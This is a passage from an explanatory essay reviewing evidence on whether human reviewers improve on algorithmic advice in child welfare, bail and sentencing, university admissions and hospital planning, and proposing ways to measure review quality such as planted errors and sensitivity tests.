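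The teams did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better, because the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than the equivalent children in the group without scores. They also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think that, with the score, the teams did not have to piece together a long family history and could give more attention to the new allegation. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty.

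The law ruled out a third group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done. On assumptions that favoured the algorithm, its estimated results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the teams that used it. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that algorithmic advice can improve human decisions than that human review can improve on the algorithm.

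Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a similar tool, and studies there give more direct evidence that people can correct one. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which child-welfare staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In another study they cite, staff reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation to 9%, from 20% under the algorithm alone.

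### Judges who overrule the score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies of judges who see risk scores before deciding on bail or a sentence. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending were about the same with the scores as without them. A judge may also follow a recommendation without being influenced by it, having reached the same decision independently. According to Grimon and Mills, the published evaluation covered only one judge, so its results are hard to generalise.

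A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk assessments, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Some judges are much better than others at knowing when to overrule a score. In a study of 62 judges, a minority did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct.

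Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on scores. In Virginia, risk scores influenced sentences less over time. These findings count against the idea that reviewers generally defer to machines, but not against Green's claim that reviewers' overrides often do harm. When Virginia's judges departed from the advice, they gave Black defendants longer sentences. Lee and colleagues note that judges in Kentucky overrode the recommended bail conditions in favour of harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

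### Why the results differ

Good and bad review differed most clearly in what the reviewers knew and how they used it. The Colorado teams heard an allegation that the algorithm could not take into account, and the better judges used case details that the algorithm lacked. But extra information can mislead, as the out-of-state addresses did. In another study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk, partly because they gave too much weight to the current charge.

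The Colorado social workers also had time to discuss cases with each other. About a quarter of their discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. At 15 minutes a case, the benefits agency's five reviewers could handle only 140 cases a day, even if each worked alone. To review all 3,000 in a day, the agency would need 108 reviewers.

The form of the advice probably matters too. The Colorado score summarised a family's past and left the team to decide what to do, whereas Fisher and colleagues' model commented on each participant's budget and answered follow-up questions. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on those that helped them deliberate. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors.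 Most of the field evidence concerns simple scores, so it may understate how much a language model can sway the officials who are supposed to check it.

These explanations are plausible but unproven. The field experiments did not vary information, time, group size and the form of advice separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Measuring review without a right answer

Most of these studies compare decisions with later events, such as a new arrest or a hospital admission. Researchers cannot use later events in this way to determine whether a reviewer was wrong to approve a budget that favours pensioners over nurseries.

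Even studies of judges have this problem. Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants who had high risk scores. Many of these overrides were mistakes when measured by reoffending. But a judge may accept that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 50-year-old and still think the younger defendant deserves less blame. Advice can also alter such judgements without anyone noticing. Green cites experiments with simulated cases in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations.

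Lee and colleagues measure something that doesn't require a right answer. They define algorithmic sensitivity as

AS = E[Y(high) − Y(low)]

where Y(high) is 1 if an applicant succeeds when the decision-maker sees the more favourable of two scores and 0 otherwise, Y(low) is the same for the less favourable score, and E is the average over applicants. If 40% would succeed with the higher score and 30% with the lower, sensitivity is ten percentage points.

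The researchers tested this on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different past years. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73.2% of the applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see, so they could vary the scores without knowingly giving anyone the output of a worse model.

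When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), so the true effect could easily be zero. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and treated the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention.

The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would still mean that applicants with the luckier score were about a quarter more likely to get in. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that officers who gave the scores little weight would have produced the same result as officers who used them wisely.

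A hospital could test its managers in a similar way. It might give half of them one model's argument for plan A, which turns away the ten sickest patients, and the other half an equally capable model's argument for plan B, which treats them. If 60% of the first group and 35% of the second approve plan A, their sensitivity to the choice of model is 25 percentage points. Low sensitivity could mean they ignored the advice, so the hospital should also vary something that ought to matter, such as whether another hospital nearby could treat the ten patients. Good reviewers would respond much more to that fact than to which model wrote the advice.

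### Conditions for real review

Reviewers obviously need enough time for real review, and 42 seconds is too short for a case that depends on a medical report. However, none of these studies randomly varied how long reviewers had. The Colorado teams benefited most from the score in long discussions, but those cases were probably also the hardest. Spatola warns that deadlines and productivity targets push officials towards routine acceptance.

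The case for giving reviewers independent information is stronger but also indirect, because no experiment removed that information to measure the effect. The Colorado agency kept the algorithm's inputs narrow, partly to remind staff that their expertise still mattered. This suggests that an agency designing a system should decide what information reviewers will have that the system lacks.

Green cites experiments in which people made better decisions with an algorithm's help when they recorded their own judgement before seeing its advice. But this does not guarantee that they will resist the model's influence. Fisher and colleagues' participants all submitted a budget first and still moved towards the model's political leaning. A recorded first judgement still lets an agency measure that influence. If officials who change their minds nearly always move towards the model's advice, the agency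 can investigate why.

Reviewers also need the authority to reject automated advice. The acting head of the American humanities agency noticed some of ChatGPT's bad classifications but did not control the final list. The judges' record shows that authority isn't enough. Effort may matter too, because a busy reviewer has a reason to approve if approval takes one click and refusal takes a form and a supervisor's signature. The Allegheny staff resisted wrong scores despite such a rule, but Green lists requirements for written justification and supervisor approval among the measures researchers still need to evaluate.

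An agency could plant errors to find out whether its reviewers notice them, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. If the benefits agency planted 20 wrong recommendations a day for ten days and the reviewers caught 40 of the 200, it could estimate that they catch about 20% of such errors, give or take six percentage points. Someone would have to withdraw the other 160 before they affected a claimant. Such a test could have shown whether the Polish clerks questioned so little because the system was good or because they weren't really checking. Spatola proposes a similar test of whether officials can still detect a model's failures after long use, but the field studies did not plant errors.

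Planted errors can also test reviewers on value questions, once an agency has stated its values. If the hospital has decided that all ten of its sickest patients must be treated, it can secretly include a plan that leaves out two of them. A manager who approves that plan has missed the error, whether or not the hospital's rule is a good one. This tests whether managers apply the hospital's values, but not whether they would notice that those values were wrong.

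Asking reviewers to justify their decisions in terms of values might help them correct automated advice. A manager who approved plan B would have to write that the sickest patients' claim to treatment justifies giving up 30 years of healthy life, and colleagues could then dispute that judgement. Reviewers might still have a model write their reasons for them. None of the studies tested whether requiring such reasons helps, but researchers could easily do so by requiring them from a random half of reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half caught.

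Green would require agencies to do this kind of work in advance. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human review works, and win approval through a public, democratic process. His view that reviewers generally fail looks too pessimistic after the Colorado and Allegheny studies. But results vary so much between settings that the benefits agency can infer little about its own five reviewers from the success in Colorado. It could measure their performance in two weeks.
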